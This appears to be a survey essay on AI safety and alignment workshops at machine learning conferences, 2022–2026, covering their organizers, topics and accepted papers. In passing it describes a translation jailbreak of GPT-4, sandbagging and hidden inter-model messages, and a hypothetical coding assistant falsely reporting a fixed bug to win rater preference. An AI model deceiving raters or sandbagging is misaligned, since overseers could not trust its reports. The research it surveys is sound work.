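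Robustness research may also be useful regardless of its authors' views. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and eight coauthors had a poster on KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. They trained an opponent that won more than 99 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that could not search ahead, and more than half against a version with enough search to be nearly superhuman. Human amateurs easily beat this opponent, but it defeated KataGo by tricking the program into ending the game at a moment that suited the opponent. The experiment studied adversarial attacks, but the result also matters to the catastrophic-risk community because it shows that a system can be close to superhuman at a task and still fail in ways nobody expected.

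Panellists in 2019 cautioned that solutions to near-term problems might not be general enough to help with value alignment, even where the problems look alike. For example, a defence against stickers that make an image classifier misread traffic signs might do nothing to correct an agent with the wrong goal.

The Center for AI Safety later modelled what its programmes had achieved and counted an hour of research on trojans as worth ten hours on adversarial robustness. It did not expect authors to do significantly more relevant work for the workshop than they would have done otherwise. Almost all of the benefit in the model came from a very slight change in what participants would study over the rest of their careers. People with experience of running such events guessed the size of that change, and the center acknowledged that surveys before and after would have been better.

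In the same model, the prizes look like an expensive way to recruit people. Cutting the prize money by $75,000 would have reduced the workshop's cost by about two thirds, to $35,000, and kept roughly 70 percent of the estimated benefit. I would not put much weight on either figure, since both depend on the same guesses.

At least one award went to safety research. The University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop* reports a prize for Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate, who studied how to stop an agent from causing damage that its reward function doesn't account for. They added a penalty that depends only on the agent's final impact on its surroundings, and showed in simple simulated worlds that the agent could avoid side effects and still finish its task. Safety researchers had worked on side effects for years, so the prize probably went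 to people who already shared some of the organizers' interests.

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organization in the effective altruism movement, cites the regular appearance of safety research at conferences like NeurIPS as a sign that field-building works. But OpenAI released ChatGPT nine days before the 2022 workshop, and that would have drawn researchers to language model safety even if nobody had organized anything.

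### Later workshops with narrower subjects

*AISN #45* (2024), the Center for AI Safety's review of its year, describes field-building as one of three pillars of its work, alongside research and advocacy. In December 2024 the center ran another NeurIPS workshop, *Towards Safe & Trustworthy Agents*, which accepted 34 of 51 submissions. The number accepted was about a quarter of the number of posters at the 2022 workshop, which had a much broader subject. Authors also had more choice by 2024, because NeurIPS hosted *Safe Generative AI* and other safety workshops that year.

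People who organize safety workshops aren't necessarily worried about catastrophe. The organizers of *Agents in the Wild*, for example, told ICML in 2026 that agents could do irreversible damage, and that some now interacted in agent-only communities with minimal human oversight. Someone concerned about human extinction might well say this, but so might a computer security researcher who has never thought about extinction.

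The organizers placed interpretability under monitoring in the 2022 agenda because they thought it could help people understand the goals of advanced AI. One of the posters, by Kevin Wang and four coauthors, explained how GPT-2 small, a small language model, identifies who receives something in a sentence. They traced the behaviour to 28 of the model's attention heads, components that move information between words, and sorted these into seven groups by function. Interpretability later had its own workshops at ICML in 2024, NeurIPS in 2025 and ICML again in 2026.

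Andrew Lee and Ivan Arcuschin Moreno, whom ICML listed as the organizers of the 2026 edition, gave both safety and scientific understanding as reasons for the research. They also planned a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches. Researchers who are simply curious about how networks work can participate fully in such a workshop. This probably helps it attract people, but it also makes the size of the audience a poor measure of how many are worried about catastrophic risk.

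Lisa Soder and Kevin Wei organized the workshop *Technical AI Governance Research*, then in its second year, at ICML 2026. They argued that people working on technical tools for governing AI lacked a consistent venue, and the workshop was at least partly meant to give researchers already interested in the subject a place to meet.

By 2026, some organizers treated AI safety researchers as an established group that needed to meet others. Terry Zhang, Zhijing Jin and Changling Li, who ran *Trustworthy AI for Good* at ICML, observed that the safety community often looks at what a model can do as an individual system, while people in policy and social-benefit work look at what happens when whole populations use it. They wanted to introduce safety researchers to people with other concerns, whereas Hendrycks and the other organizers in 2022 had tried to interest mainstream researchers in safety.

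### Meetings beside the conferences

Some events are held alongside a conference because the right people are already in town. On 28 November 2022, during NeurIPS, Orpheus Lummis and Mauricio Luduena held a one-day meeting near the convention centre in New Orleans. *AI Safety Unconference NeurIPS 2022* (2022) describes it as a free, private event for up to 100 people, who had to apply. Earlier editions took place in 2018 and 2019. The organizers partnered with the Center for AI Safety, and Nisan Stiennon funded the event.

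An unconference has few prepared talks, and participants supply most of the content. At this one, participants could lead a half-hour discussion or give a ten-minute talk, and they spent the rest of the day talking in groups or pairs. The organizers had confirmed participants from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and several universities. They suggested reading that included Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the center's own introduction to AI risk, so newcomers could learn the case for catastrophic risk before arriving.

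Lummis also organized an ML Safety social at NeurIPS that week with David Krueger, according to Trustworthy ML Resources' *NeurIPS 2022*. It took place at the convention centre and was open to people interested in AI safety as well as those already working on it. Participants could request one-on-one meetings, and the organizers hoped they would find friends and collaborators. Krueger spoke at the online workshop the following week.

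FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, runs a series of private meetings called the Alignment Workshop. It held one in Seoul on 6 July 2026, four days before ICML's workshops began in the same city. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) lists earlier ones in San Francisco, New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore, San Diego and London. Four of those six cities have hosted at least one of the three conferences since 2022, which makes it easier for researchers to attend both the workshop and the conference.

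The Seoul event was meant to improve understanding of the potential risks from artificial general intelligence and explore ways to reduce them. FAR.AI describes the participants as leading machine learning researchers, practitioners and policy experts, which suggests that it selects people partly for their standing. The event's page gives neither the selection criteria nor an attendance figure. Kimin Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, and Xudong Pan of Fudan University in Shanghai formed the programme committee. The 11 speakers included Noam Brown of OpenAI, Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich, Myuhng-Joo Kim of South Korea's AI safety institute, and Stephen Casper of MIT, the lead author of the 2023 survey of RLHF's problems.

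Conversations there were off the record by default. Reporters could attend but needed a participant's explicit agreement to quote them, and speakers in the main room chose whether to go on the record. This rule may make it easier for company employees to speak frankly about risks, but outsiders can learn much less about the discussions than they can from a workshop that publishes its papers.

### Open calls and invitations

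An open call for papers can reach people the organizers don't know. A doctoral student working on image classifiers needs only a suitable paper, and may discover the catastrophic-risk community by submitting it to a workshop that offers a prize. For the same reason, the organizers have little control over what people take from the event. The student might present a poster for 45 minutes and never hear an argument about existential risk.

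People who spend a day at a private meeting discussing the risks of advanced AI in small groups will almost certainly hear the arguments, and they can raise objections and get answers. But hosts can invite only people they know about, and an application form mostly attracts people who are already interested. The unconference's organizers quoted two past participants, Stuart Armstrong and Adam Gleave, who were both AI safety researchers. Gleave had enjoyed meeting others with shared research interests and said that the small discussion groups had offered new perspectives, which is a real benefit but different from recruiting someone new.

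A social falls somewhere between the two. Attendees need a conference registration but no paper or separate invitation. The Center for AI Safety estimated that an ML safety social at NeurIPS cost about $15 per participant, compared with $200 for the workshop, and did nearly ten times as much good per dollar. Both estimates of benefit rest on the same guesses about careers, and the center added that socials are much harder to expand.

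One format can also lead people to another, because some of the same people take part in both. Zhijing Jin spoke at FAR.AI's meeting in Seoul on 6 July 2026 and co-organized *Trustworthy AI for Good*, an ICML workshop with an open call, on 10 July. A newcomer who submitted a paper to that workshop could have met someone who attends the private meetings, and perhaps been invited to the next one.

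## The Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research workshop

The workshop on *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research* (SoLaR) is the clearest attempt at these conferences to bring AI ethics and AI safety researchers into one programme. It took place at NeurIPS in 2023 and 2024, then at COLM, a newer conference on language modelling, in 2025. The organizers of the 2022 safety workshop had tried to interest the rest of the field in catastrophic risk, whereas SoLaR's organizers invited people who already worried about language models, though often for different reasons. SoLaR included papers on both ethics and safety, but few combined the two.

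### Who organized it

NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2023) lists twelve organizers for the first edition, held on 16 December 2023: Usman Anwar, Su Lin Blodgett, Samuel Bowman, Alan Chan, Xin Chen, Yawen Duan, Kawin Ethayarajh, Jakob Foerster, Robert Kirk, David Krueger, Roberta Raileanu and Laura Ruis.

Several of them worked on safety. Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Cambridge, wrote on a university page that he was broadly interested in work that could reduce the risk of human extinction from out-of-control AI. His narrower interests included reward modelling and preventing the deployment of socially harmful systems, which are closer to the concerns of the other two communities.

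Anwar, one of Krueger's doctoral students, wanted to find ways for people to communicate rich preferences to AI agents, including preferences that change over time. This is preference learning, but funders concerned about advanced AI supported it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Usman Anwar* page, Anwar held fellowships from that institute and Open Philanthropy. Anwar and Krueger also co-authored the 2023 survey of RLHF's problems.

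Bowman worked on language processing before moving into safety, and completed a doctorate in 2016 on early neural network models for text. At New York University, Bowman ran a group that studied language models, alignment and sometimes linguistic syntax, and was setting up a new AI safety group. The page describing these groups also included an appeal to join Giving What We Can, an effective altruism organization whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Bowman led the university's Alignment Research Group from 2022 to 2024 and has also worked on technical safety at Anthropic while on long-term leave from the university.

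Blodgett was a senior researcher in the fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE) group at Microsoft Research Montréal. Blodgett studied how to anticipate, measure and reduce the harms of language technologies, with close attention to the social settings in which people use language.

Half of the team changed for the second edition. Anwar, Krueger, Chan, Duan, Kirk and Chen stayed, while Bowman and Blodgett were among those who left. NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* (2024) lists six new organizers: Yejin Choi, Maarten Sap, Abulhair Saparov, Kayo Yin, Liwei Jiang and Valentina Pyatkin. Because Krueger and Anwar provided continuity, SoLaR looks more like safety researchers inviting ethics researchers than the reverse, although the backgrounds of a few organizers are weak evidence for this.

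### What they asked for

SoLaR's *Call for Papers* (2024) lists nine main topics, each with examples of suitable work. Topics from the ethics community include bias and exclusion, crowdwork (the paid labelling and rating that model developers depend on), and the use of language models for languages with little digital text. The examples for bias and exclusion include papers on anti-Muslim bias in language models and on gender bias in reference letters written by models.

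Another topic is "safety, robustness, and alignment". Its examples include a paper defining reward hacking and another on training a helpful and harmless assistant with RLHF. Separate topics cover security and privacy, and auditing, red-teaming and evaluation. Examples of the latter include a critique of AI audits and MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that measures how far agents give up ethical behaviour to earn reward. Both communities test models for bad behaviour, so their methods are probably closest in this last topic.

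The organizers justified the broad call mainly by pointing to the technology's broad effects. SoLaR (2024) also appeals to a "shared commitment to promoting fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety" and argues that researchers should deal with risks and harms from the earliest stages of development. The appeal treats safety as one of several values that everyone involved already holds, and leaves aside the two communities' dispute over priorities. A workshop can do this because it doesn't have to rank the subjects it accepts.

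In their description for NeurIPS 2024, the organizers stated more directly that they aimed to promote collaboration and dialogue between the AI safety and FATE communities, and between technical and policy researchers. The 2023 description did not name any communities.

The 2024 call also set up two tracks with separate reviewers. The technical track was for experiments, algorithms and mathematical theory, and the sociotechnical track was for qualitative studies, policy proposals and conceptual work from fields such as law and philosophy. As a rough guide, the organizers suggested the sociotechnical track for any paper that would suit FAccT (formerly FAT*) or AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. They also allowed submissions of non-scientific papers already published outside machine learning, which made it easier for legal scholars to take part.

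The tracks divided papers by method. An experiment on gender bias and an experiment on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, would both go to the technical reviewers, while a critical essay on training data would go to the other reviewers. Such essays got reviewers who knew that kind of work, but the two groups had less contact, since the people reviewing experiments had no reason to read the essays before the workshop.

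### Speakers and panels

The workshop had six invited talks in 2023. Deborah Raji spoke on evaluations grounded in real-world harms, Diyi Yang on language models and culture, and Choi on privacy and pluralistic values. Andy Zou presented universal jailbreaks. Owain Evans asked whether models can reason without writing out their steps, which matters for supervising models by reading their reasoning. Anton Korinek linked economic disruption with alignment.

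Sara Hooker moderated an hour-long panel with David Bau, Roger Grosse, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Stella Biderman. Bau and Prabhakaran also had posters that day. Bau and seven coauthors built a monitor that stops unsafe actions while people test AI agents on the open internet, and Prabhakaran and four coauthors proposed a framework for analysing how training data represent people.

The 2024 panel discussed a more divisive question, whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more capable and general language models, up to artificial general intelligence. SoLaR's published programme lists Foerster as moderator and Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell and Jeff Clune as panellists. Bengio had publicly warned about extinction, while Mitchell was known for work in AI ethics, including *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, one of the papers in the call's reading list. Members of both communities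 could answer no, some because such systems might escape control and others because building them harms people now. Of everything in the three programmes, this panel was the best opportunity to find out whether the two groups could agree on a conclusion for different reasons.

The five invited speakers that year were Been Kim (interpretability), Zico Kolter (robustness), Rida Qadri (culture), Peter Henderson (law) and Hannah Rose Kirk, who described two randomized trials run inside the UK government on the societal effects of AI. A year earlier, Kirk was lead author of a SoLaR poster, *The Empty Signifier Problem*, on the many meanings of "alignment".

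### What the accepted papers were about

SoLaR accepted 60 papers in 2023. The table lists each one once, under its main subject, judged from its title and abstract.

| Main subject | Papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bias, fairness and the people represented in data | 12 | Detecting subtle misogyny in film subtitles |
| Jailbreaks, privacy and detecting machine-written text | 10 | Working out whether a person's writing was used in training |
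| Alignment and preference tuning | 9 | A simpler substitute for the reinforcement learning in RLHF |
| How models work internally | 9 | Locating the parts of a model involved in lying |
| Reliability and general evaluation | 9 | Checking whether personality tests work on language models |
| Governance and accountability | 5 | An international consortium for evaluating AI risks |
| Tests for agents and more capable systems | 4 | Whether a model knows that it is being tested |
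| Other | 2 | Simulating an inner monologue for questions about images |

Bias and fairness formed the largest group, with a fifth of the papers, so the ethics community's subjects had a substantial place in the workshop. The grouping is a matter of judgment, and several papers could fit elsewhere. For example, a paper on fairness in "unlearning", the removal of unwanted information from a trained model, is counted under fairness here but could have gone under alignment.

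The catastrophic-risk community's share is harder to measure because its members also work on interpretability, jailbreaks and governance. Only the four papers on agents and more capable systems, and a few on governance, are clearly close to its central worries. In one of these papers, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr addressed how to evaluate a system that is better than its human judges. They looked for contradictions in a model's answers, such as a chess engine giving opposing evaluations of equivalent positions, because people can recognize these without knowing the right answer. None of the 60 abstracts mention extinction or existential risk.

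A few papers did connect the communities' concerns, and the organizers gave their best paper award to one of them. Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little digital text and sent them to GPT-4. The model gave usable help towards the harmful goal 79 percent of the time, about as often as with the best jailbreaks then known. The researchers traced the weakness to unequal safety training across languages. That inequality had previously harmed mostly speakers of the neglected languages, but because anyone can use a translation service, it had become a security problem for everybody.

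Another example is work on preference learning by Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. They studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the training data, such as differences between raters. They proved that, when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning combines judgements by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how it fares in comparisons with all the others. The result can differ from the option with the highest average benefit, and raters gain an incentive to misreport their preferences. The proof puts the ethics community's question about whose values a system serves into mathematical form. The work also had a practical use in safety, because chatbots became less vulnerable to jailbreaks when the reward model was made to estimate a range of possible scores for each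 answer.

Most of the bias papers had no such link to safety. Only one person who worked on the twelve bias papers, David B. Emerson, also had a paper in another group, on software for studying the internals of large models. This is weak evidence that the groups were separate, since few people present two papers at a single workshop. But the papers shared a 90-minute poster session, where their authors could talk to one another.

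The 2024 edition accepted 71 papers. Eight titles contained a form of "bias", "fairness" or "stereotype" in the social sense, the same number as in 2023, so ethics remained about as prominent. Concerns about advanced AI became more prominent. Three papers dealt with sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could, and others dealt with hidden messages between models, reward hacking, and agents that improve other agents. One of the six papers chosen for short talks was about fairness.

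### The move to COLM

The third edition took place in Montreal on 10 October 2025, as part of the second Conference on Language Modeling. SoLaR (2025) lists Yulia Tsvetkov, David Duvenaud and Golnoosh Farnadi as the three invited speakers. Tsvetkov's subject was the safety and ethics of AI agents in health, and Duvenaud's was the danger that institutions and states will seek power after artificial general intelligence arrives, even if alignment succeeds. The topics in SoLaR's *Submission Guide* (2025) are nearly the same as in 2024, and the workshop kept its two tracks.

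The organizers gave no reason for the move in either place. COLM was an obvious fit, since everyone there works on language models. COLM's *Call for Workshops* (2025) also put building new communities and connections first among its aims. It asked anyone bringing a workshop from another venue to explain what had gone well and why it should happen again. The chairs expected room for only eight to ten workshops, so COLM was not necessarily easier to get into. A rejection from NeurIPS that year can't explain the move, because COLM's deadline of 14 April came before NeurIPS's.

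The workshop moved after 2024, so a count limited to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR no longer includes it. SoLaR was the only title at NeurIPS 2023 that matched the narrow rule, and one of five in 2024. If it had stayed in 2025 and displaced a workshop on an unrelated subject, that year's count would have been four instead of three. Anyone who used the count to measure interest in safety would therefore mistake the move for a decline in interest. The similarly titled workshop in Mexico City in 2025 was a different one.

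### Two other workshops with several communities under one title

A year before SoLaR, the NeurIPS workshop *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* tried a similar combination. Its organizers wanted to connect researchers in security, privacy, fairness and ethics, and they covered machine learning in general rather than only language models. They held it online on the same day as the *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, so researchers interested in both social responsibility and catastrophic risk had to choose between two programmes, whereas SoLaR offered them one.

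*Trustworthy AI for Good*, held at ICML in Seoul on 10 July 2026 and accepted for NeurIPS that December, brings together the AI safety, social-good and policy communities (AI4GOOD, 2026), a different set of groups from SoLaR's. Social-good researchers mostly try to apply AI to public problems, so they overlap only partly with the ethics researchers SoLaR had in mind, many of whom study the damage AI does. The organizers argue that turning safer models into benefits for society matters as much as making them safer, which is a more specific reason for combining groups than SoLaR's appeal to shared values.

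The call for papers covered evaluation and alignment, evidence of social benefit, disinformation, and the use of AI by public institutions. It also had special themes on civic discourse and on cooperation among AI systems and people. The Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored a prize and travel grants for the cooperation theme. Lewis Hammond, one of the foundation's researchers, sat on the panel with Gopal Sarma of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Bengio, who had been on SoLaR's 2024 panel, gave a talk by video.

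Hammond had also coauthored a prizewinning paper at the 2022 safety workshop and a SoLaR poster in 2023. The poster introduced a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players must balance military conquest against the welfare of their own populations. Language models playing it achieved high overall welfare, but other players could exploit them. This research would have suited the cooperation theme in 2026. A study of gender bias in language models would have been harder to place because none of the 2026 headings mention bias, fairness or exclusion. Its author would have had to present it as an example of harmful model behaviour or unintended harm to a population.

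## Workshops on learning from human preferences

Preference-learning researchers ran their own workshops at these conferences, and in 2024 they began to call their subject alignment in the announcements. The call for the main workshop in 2023 had mentioned neither alignment nor safety. A year later, some of the same people organized a workshop with "AI Alignment" in its title, and four of its eight speakers and panellists were safety researchers. Safety did not become steadily more prominent after that. By 2026, organizers mostly used "alignment" to mean fitting a model to some source of feedback, and they differed over what that source should be.

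### The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning

Viktor Bengs, Robert Busa-Fekete, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh, Branislav Kveton and Aadirupa Saha organized *The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning* at ICML in Honolulu on 28 July 2023. Bengs worked at LMU Munich and the others at Google, Amazon and Apple. Most came from research on bandits and ranking. Several specialized in dueling bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and finds out only which one won. A search engine faces this problem when it mixes the results of two ranking methods and records which results people click.

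In *CALL FOR PAPER*, the workshop's organizers, Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2023), used the success of chatbots as a reason to meet. They began with robotics, self-driving cars and the fine-tuning of language models, but added that the core ideas had been "percolating through our communities for a long time." To show the range of these communities, they listed 18 topics, including dueling bandits, recommender systems, econometrics, and social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual judgements into a group decision. The workshop's website, ICML's *The Many Facets of Preference-based Learning* (2023), calls chatbots a "recent success story" that showed what preference feedback could do.

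The call does not contain the words "safety" or "alignment" or refer to catastrophic risk. Fairness is the topic closest to the ethics community's concerns. The organizers said that comparisons are less biased than numerical ratings, but they apparently meant measurement error rather than discrimination.

Several invited talks were as technical as the topic list suggests. *Dueling Bandits for Online Preference Learning* (Yue, 2023) covered the organizers' speciality, and *Learning from Pairwise Preferences* (Joachims, 2023) traced the use of comparisons from search rankings to chatbots. Chi Jin asked whether RLHF is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, since a comparison seems to carry less information than a numerical reward.

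In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Jin (2024) argues that reinforcement learning from human preferences is, in many cases, not much harder than standard reinforcement learning. If people's preferences come from underlying rewards plus some randomness, a standard algorithm works as long as it tolerates small errors in the reward. Arbitrary preferences can be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. For these, Jin uses methods from game theory to find a "von Neumann winner," a policy that wins at least half the time against any rival. These results concern how hard it is to learn what people prefer, not whether they prefer the right things.

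Dorsa Sadigh, who had also spoken at the 2022 safety workshop, used "aligning" in the usual preference-learning sense. In her *Aligning Robots with Human Preferences* at ICML, a robot learns a reward function by asking a person the most informative questions it can, so that it needs fewer answers.

Vincent Conitzer's talk on eliciting human judgements for moral AI was probably the closest to the ethics community's interests. A few months later, *Social Choice for AI Alignment* (Conitzer, 2024) asked which people get to provide the feedback in RLHF and how developers should weigh conflicting answers.

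The programme of ICML's workshop *The Many Facets of Preference-Based Learning* lists at least 41 papers. In one, William Knox and six coauthors studied what people are judging when they compare two clips of an agent's behaviour. Algorithms usually assume that people prefer the clip in which the agent collects more reward. But people might judge the agent's decisions instead, and choose a clip with a good move that has not yet led to reward. If they do, the algorithm learns something other than the reward. In another paper, Alexandre Ramé and coauthors tuned copies of a model on different rewards and averaged the tuned copies, which gave them a range of compromises between competing preferences.

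### One formula and two kinds of worry

Most of this work relies on a model of how people choose, usually the Bradley–Terry model already described for RLHF's reward model. Under Bradley–Terry, a person prefers an output scoring r1 to one scoring r2 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(r2 − r1)).

Suppose a programming assistant has failed to fix a bug. It can either say, falsely, that the bug is gone or admit that it failed. Raters who do not run the code find the false answer more helpful, so it scores 1.5 and the honest one 0.5. By the formula, raters choose the false answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73 percent of the time.

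Developers do the reverse and estimate scores from choices. If 73 of 100 raters choose the false answer, its estimated lead in score is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. With only 100 comparisons, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. Developers can estimate only the gap between the scores, because adding 5 points to both leaves every probability unchanged.

A single score also may not represent all raters. Suppose half are beginners, for whom the false answer leads by 3 points, and half are experienced programmers, for whom it trails by 1. The average lead is 1 point. Beginners choose the false answer 95 percent of the time and programmers 27 percent, which makes 61 percent overall. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled choices therefore gives a lead of only 0.45 points.

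Another concern is that a model may deceive its raters. The score depends on what raters can see, so it rewards answers that look good to them. More data doesn't fix this. If 7,300 of 10,000 raters choose the false answer, the interval narrows to between 0.95 and 1.04, but the false answer still scores higher. Comparisons also can't distinguish an honest model from one that is honest only when it expects someone to check, if both give the same answers during training.

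Training can also turn a modest preference into a near certainty. In the standard mathematical version of RLHF, the best policy multiplies the original model's odds of one answer over another by e^((r1 − r2)/β), where r1 and r2 are the answers' reward scores and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the original model was equally likely to bluff or admit failure, β is 0.1, and bluffing scores 1 point higher, the odds become about 22,000 to 1 in favour of bluffing.

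Direct preference optimization uses the same relation in reverse. Rafael Rafailov and five coauthors, who introduced the method, had a paper at the Honolulu workshop. If q1 and q2 are the original model's probabilities for the two answers, and p1 and p2 are the tuned model's, then

r1 − r2 = β × [ln(p1/q1) − ln(p2/q2)]

"Direct Preference Optimization" trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another, based on the difference between their rewards. The paper replaces that difference with an expression that uses only the probabilities that the model being trained and a fixed reference model assign to the two answers. This does not address the concern that models may learn to deceive raters, because an answer that fools the raters still wins the comparison.

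### Two other workshops in 2023

The day after the Honolulu workshop, ICML hosted another, *Interactive Learning with Implicit Human Feedback* (2023), on learning from less explicit signals such as gestures, eye movements and facial expressions. Akanksha Saran, Andi Peng, Andreea Bobu, Tengyang Xie, Anca Dragan and John Langford organized it. Daniel Brown gave a talk on the pitfalls of learning rewards from human feedback, and Samuel Bowman, who co-organized SoLaR that December, was on a panel. Only one of the 38 papers has "safety" in its title, and it is about learning constraints that several tasks share.

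These researchers already knew that learning systems could be gamed, but usually by people. Thomas Kleine Buening, Saha and two coauthors had a paper there on clickbait, in which creators competing for a recommendation have an incentive to mislead. The deception problem is similar, except that the model itself has the incentive.

The third workshop, held at NeurIPS in New Orleans on 15 December 2023, was about instruction tuning, which trains a language model on requests paired with good responses. NeurIPS's *Instruction Tuning and Instruction Following* (2023) lists Qinyuan Ye, Yizhong Wang, Shayne Longpre, Yao Fu and Daniel Khashabi as the main organizers. They wanted an open forum because companies restricted access to the leading models. They hoped to bring together five fields, including AI safety, robotics and computer vision. Their description refers to models that follow instructions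 covering many "needs, preferences, and values," but does not use the word "alignment."

Two of the talks were about collecting preferences more cheaply or more accurately. In *Empowering instruction following research with language models as simulators*, Hashimoto proposed using language models to imitate human annotators so that academics could test tuning methods cheaply. In *Beyond Instruction Following*, Alex Tamkin discussed using language models to find out what people want. Tamkin worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in catastrophic risk, but that does not by itself show that his talk was about it.

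Bandit researchers began using the newer vocabulary at about the same time. *Do You Prefer Learning with Preferences*, a tutorial at NeurIPS that month, covered dueling bandits and their generalizations for 90 minutes, then ended with a panel called "Human-AI Alignment: Preference & Beyond."

### Models of human feedback

The 2024 workshop *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment* used the new word, "alignment", in its title. ICML hosted it in Vienna on 26 July 2024 and in Vancouver on 18 July 2025. The first edition's organizers were Kleine Buening, Christos Dimitrakakis, Scott Niekum, Constantin Rothkopf, Saha, Harshit Sikchi and Lirong Xia. Five of the seven had organized or written papers for ICML's two feedback workshops in 2023, so the new workshop largely continued existing work.

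The organizers defined alignment as agreement with human intentions and values, and ICML (2024) calls it one of the main barriers to using AI safely and ethically. They objected that researchers usually assume people are rational, unbiased and much alike in their opinions. These assumptions raise mainly statistical questions, but Sikchi (2024), in *CfP*, also asked how to ensure alignment when the model of the human is wrong. A rater who fails to notice a lie is one example. The organizers' call for papers listed nine topics, including "Human-AI Alignment, AI Safety, Cooperative AI", robotics, operations research and behavioural economics.

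The safety researchers Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and David Lindner of Google DeepMind gave two of the four talks. Ariel Procaccia, who works on social choice, and the economist Tracy Liu gave the other two. Two more safety researchers, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and David Krueger, were on the four-person panel. Of the preference-learning workshops, this one provides the strongest evidence that the two communities spoke to the same audience.

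Kleine Buening was the only organizer who stayed for the second edition. The new organizers were Belen Martin Urcelay, Micah Carroll, Maria Teresa Parreira, Andreas Krause and Dragan, who by then led safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. Stephen Casper was on the panel. The talks covered human-robot teams, the limits of preferences, personalization, and what AI researchers can learn from how human societies align their members.

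The programme of ICML's *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)* lists 68 papers. Three have "safe" or "safety" in their titles, but Zeming Wei coauthored all three, so they don't represent three separate groups. Six titles mention personalization. Some papers addressed statistical concerns. For example, Jenny Huang and three coauthors found that dropping a handful of recorded preferences can change which language model ranks first.

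A few other papers came closer to the worry about deception without using the word "safety." Hadi Khalaf and four coauthors studied reward hacking after training, when a system generates several answers and picks the one with the highest score. Adrien Majka and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi contributed to two papers on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimize for it. Emilio Barkett and two coauthors tested language models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Five papers dealt with such failures, including one on over-optimization in direct preference methods. A researcher worried about catastrophic risk would have found people to talk to, but most participants were working on other topics.

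### Pluralistic alignment

*Pluralistic Alignment* dealt with disagreement among the people a model is supposed to serve. It ran at NeurIPS in December 2024 and at ICML in Seoul on 11 July 2026. Ruyuan Wan, Maarten Sap, Dongyeop Kang and Amy Zhang helped organize both editions. The other organizers were Mikhail Terekhov, Moksh Jain, Mitchell Gordon, Caglar Gulcehre and He He in 2024, and JinYeong Bak, Yohan Jo, Liwei Jiang, Taylor Sorensen and Kshitish Ghate in 2026.

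Here an aligned system is one that treats people with different values fairly. *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of this goal. A model could present the whole range of reasonable answers to a question, let users steer it towards a particular point of view, or give different answers in the same proportions as a given population. These versions can conflict. If 90 percent of a population holds one view, a model that matches that population will rarely mention the other, so it does poorly on the first version.

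NeurIPS accepted at least 43 papers for the first edition. One of them, *PAL* by Chen, Chen and colleagues, offered a remedy for the problem of the beginners and the programmers. They criticized methods that assume everyone has the same preferences. Their model places people and answers in a shared space, where each person prefers the closer answer, and represents the population as a mixture of types. In the bug example, such a model could give each group its own score instead of combining them into a misleading 0.45. It would also show that experienced programmers dislike the false answer, but a developer would still have to decide that their opinion should count for more.

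Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who had a paper at the 2024 workshop, reviewed work on pluralistic, democratic and collective alignment in *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, a talk published by FAR.AI that October. Kasirzadeh (2024) found "not much concern about safety questions" in this work. Developers also have to decide what counts as a value, whose values to collect and how to settle conflicts, and Kasirzadeh found that they often made these choices without a theory to justify them. The result could be "pluralistic washing," where a developer adds a few perspectives without addressing the hard questions.

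The organizers of ICML's *Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) named AI safety first among the fields they wanted to bring together, ahead of political philosophy, social science and human-computer interaction. But they grouped the suggested topics under philosophy, machine learning, human-computer interaction, social sciences, policy and applications, and none of the topics concerns a system that deceives people or escapes their control. The closest is probably how to deal with a pluralistic system that represents values offensive to some cultural groups. The workshop received so many submissions that the organizers required submitters to provide one reviewer per paper.

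The ICLR 2025 workshop *Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* broadened "alignment" to mean an "ongoing, reciprocal process" in which people and AI systems adapt to each other. Someone who fears losing control of AI could see people adapting to machines as part of the problem. The workshop's 15 organizers included Dawn Song, who also helped organize the 2022 safety workshop.

### Feedback from the world

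Shao-Hua Sun and Xingyou Song organized *RLxF: RL from World Feedback* at ICML on 10 July 2026. They wanted to depend less on human feedback, whereas the pluralists wanted feedback from more kinds of people. Sun and Song argued that human judgement limits how far training can scale, how objective it is and how many tasks it covers. They proposed adding signals that developers can measure, such as energy use, delays, health indicators and market responses, and they wanted systems "meaningfully aligned with real-world objectives."

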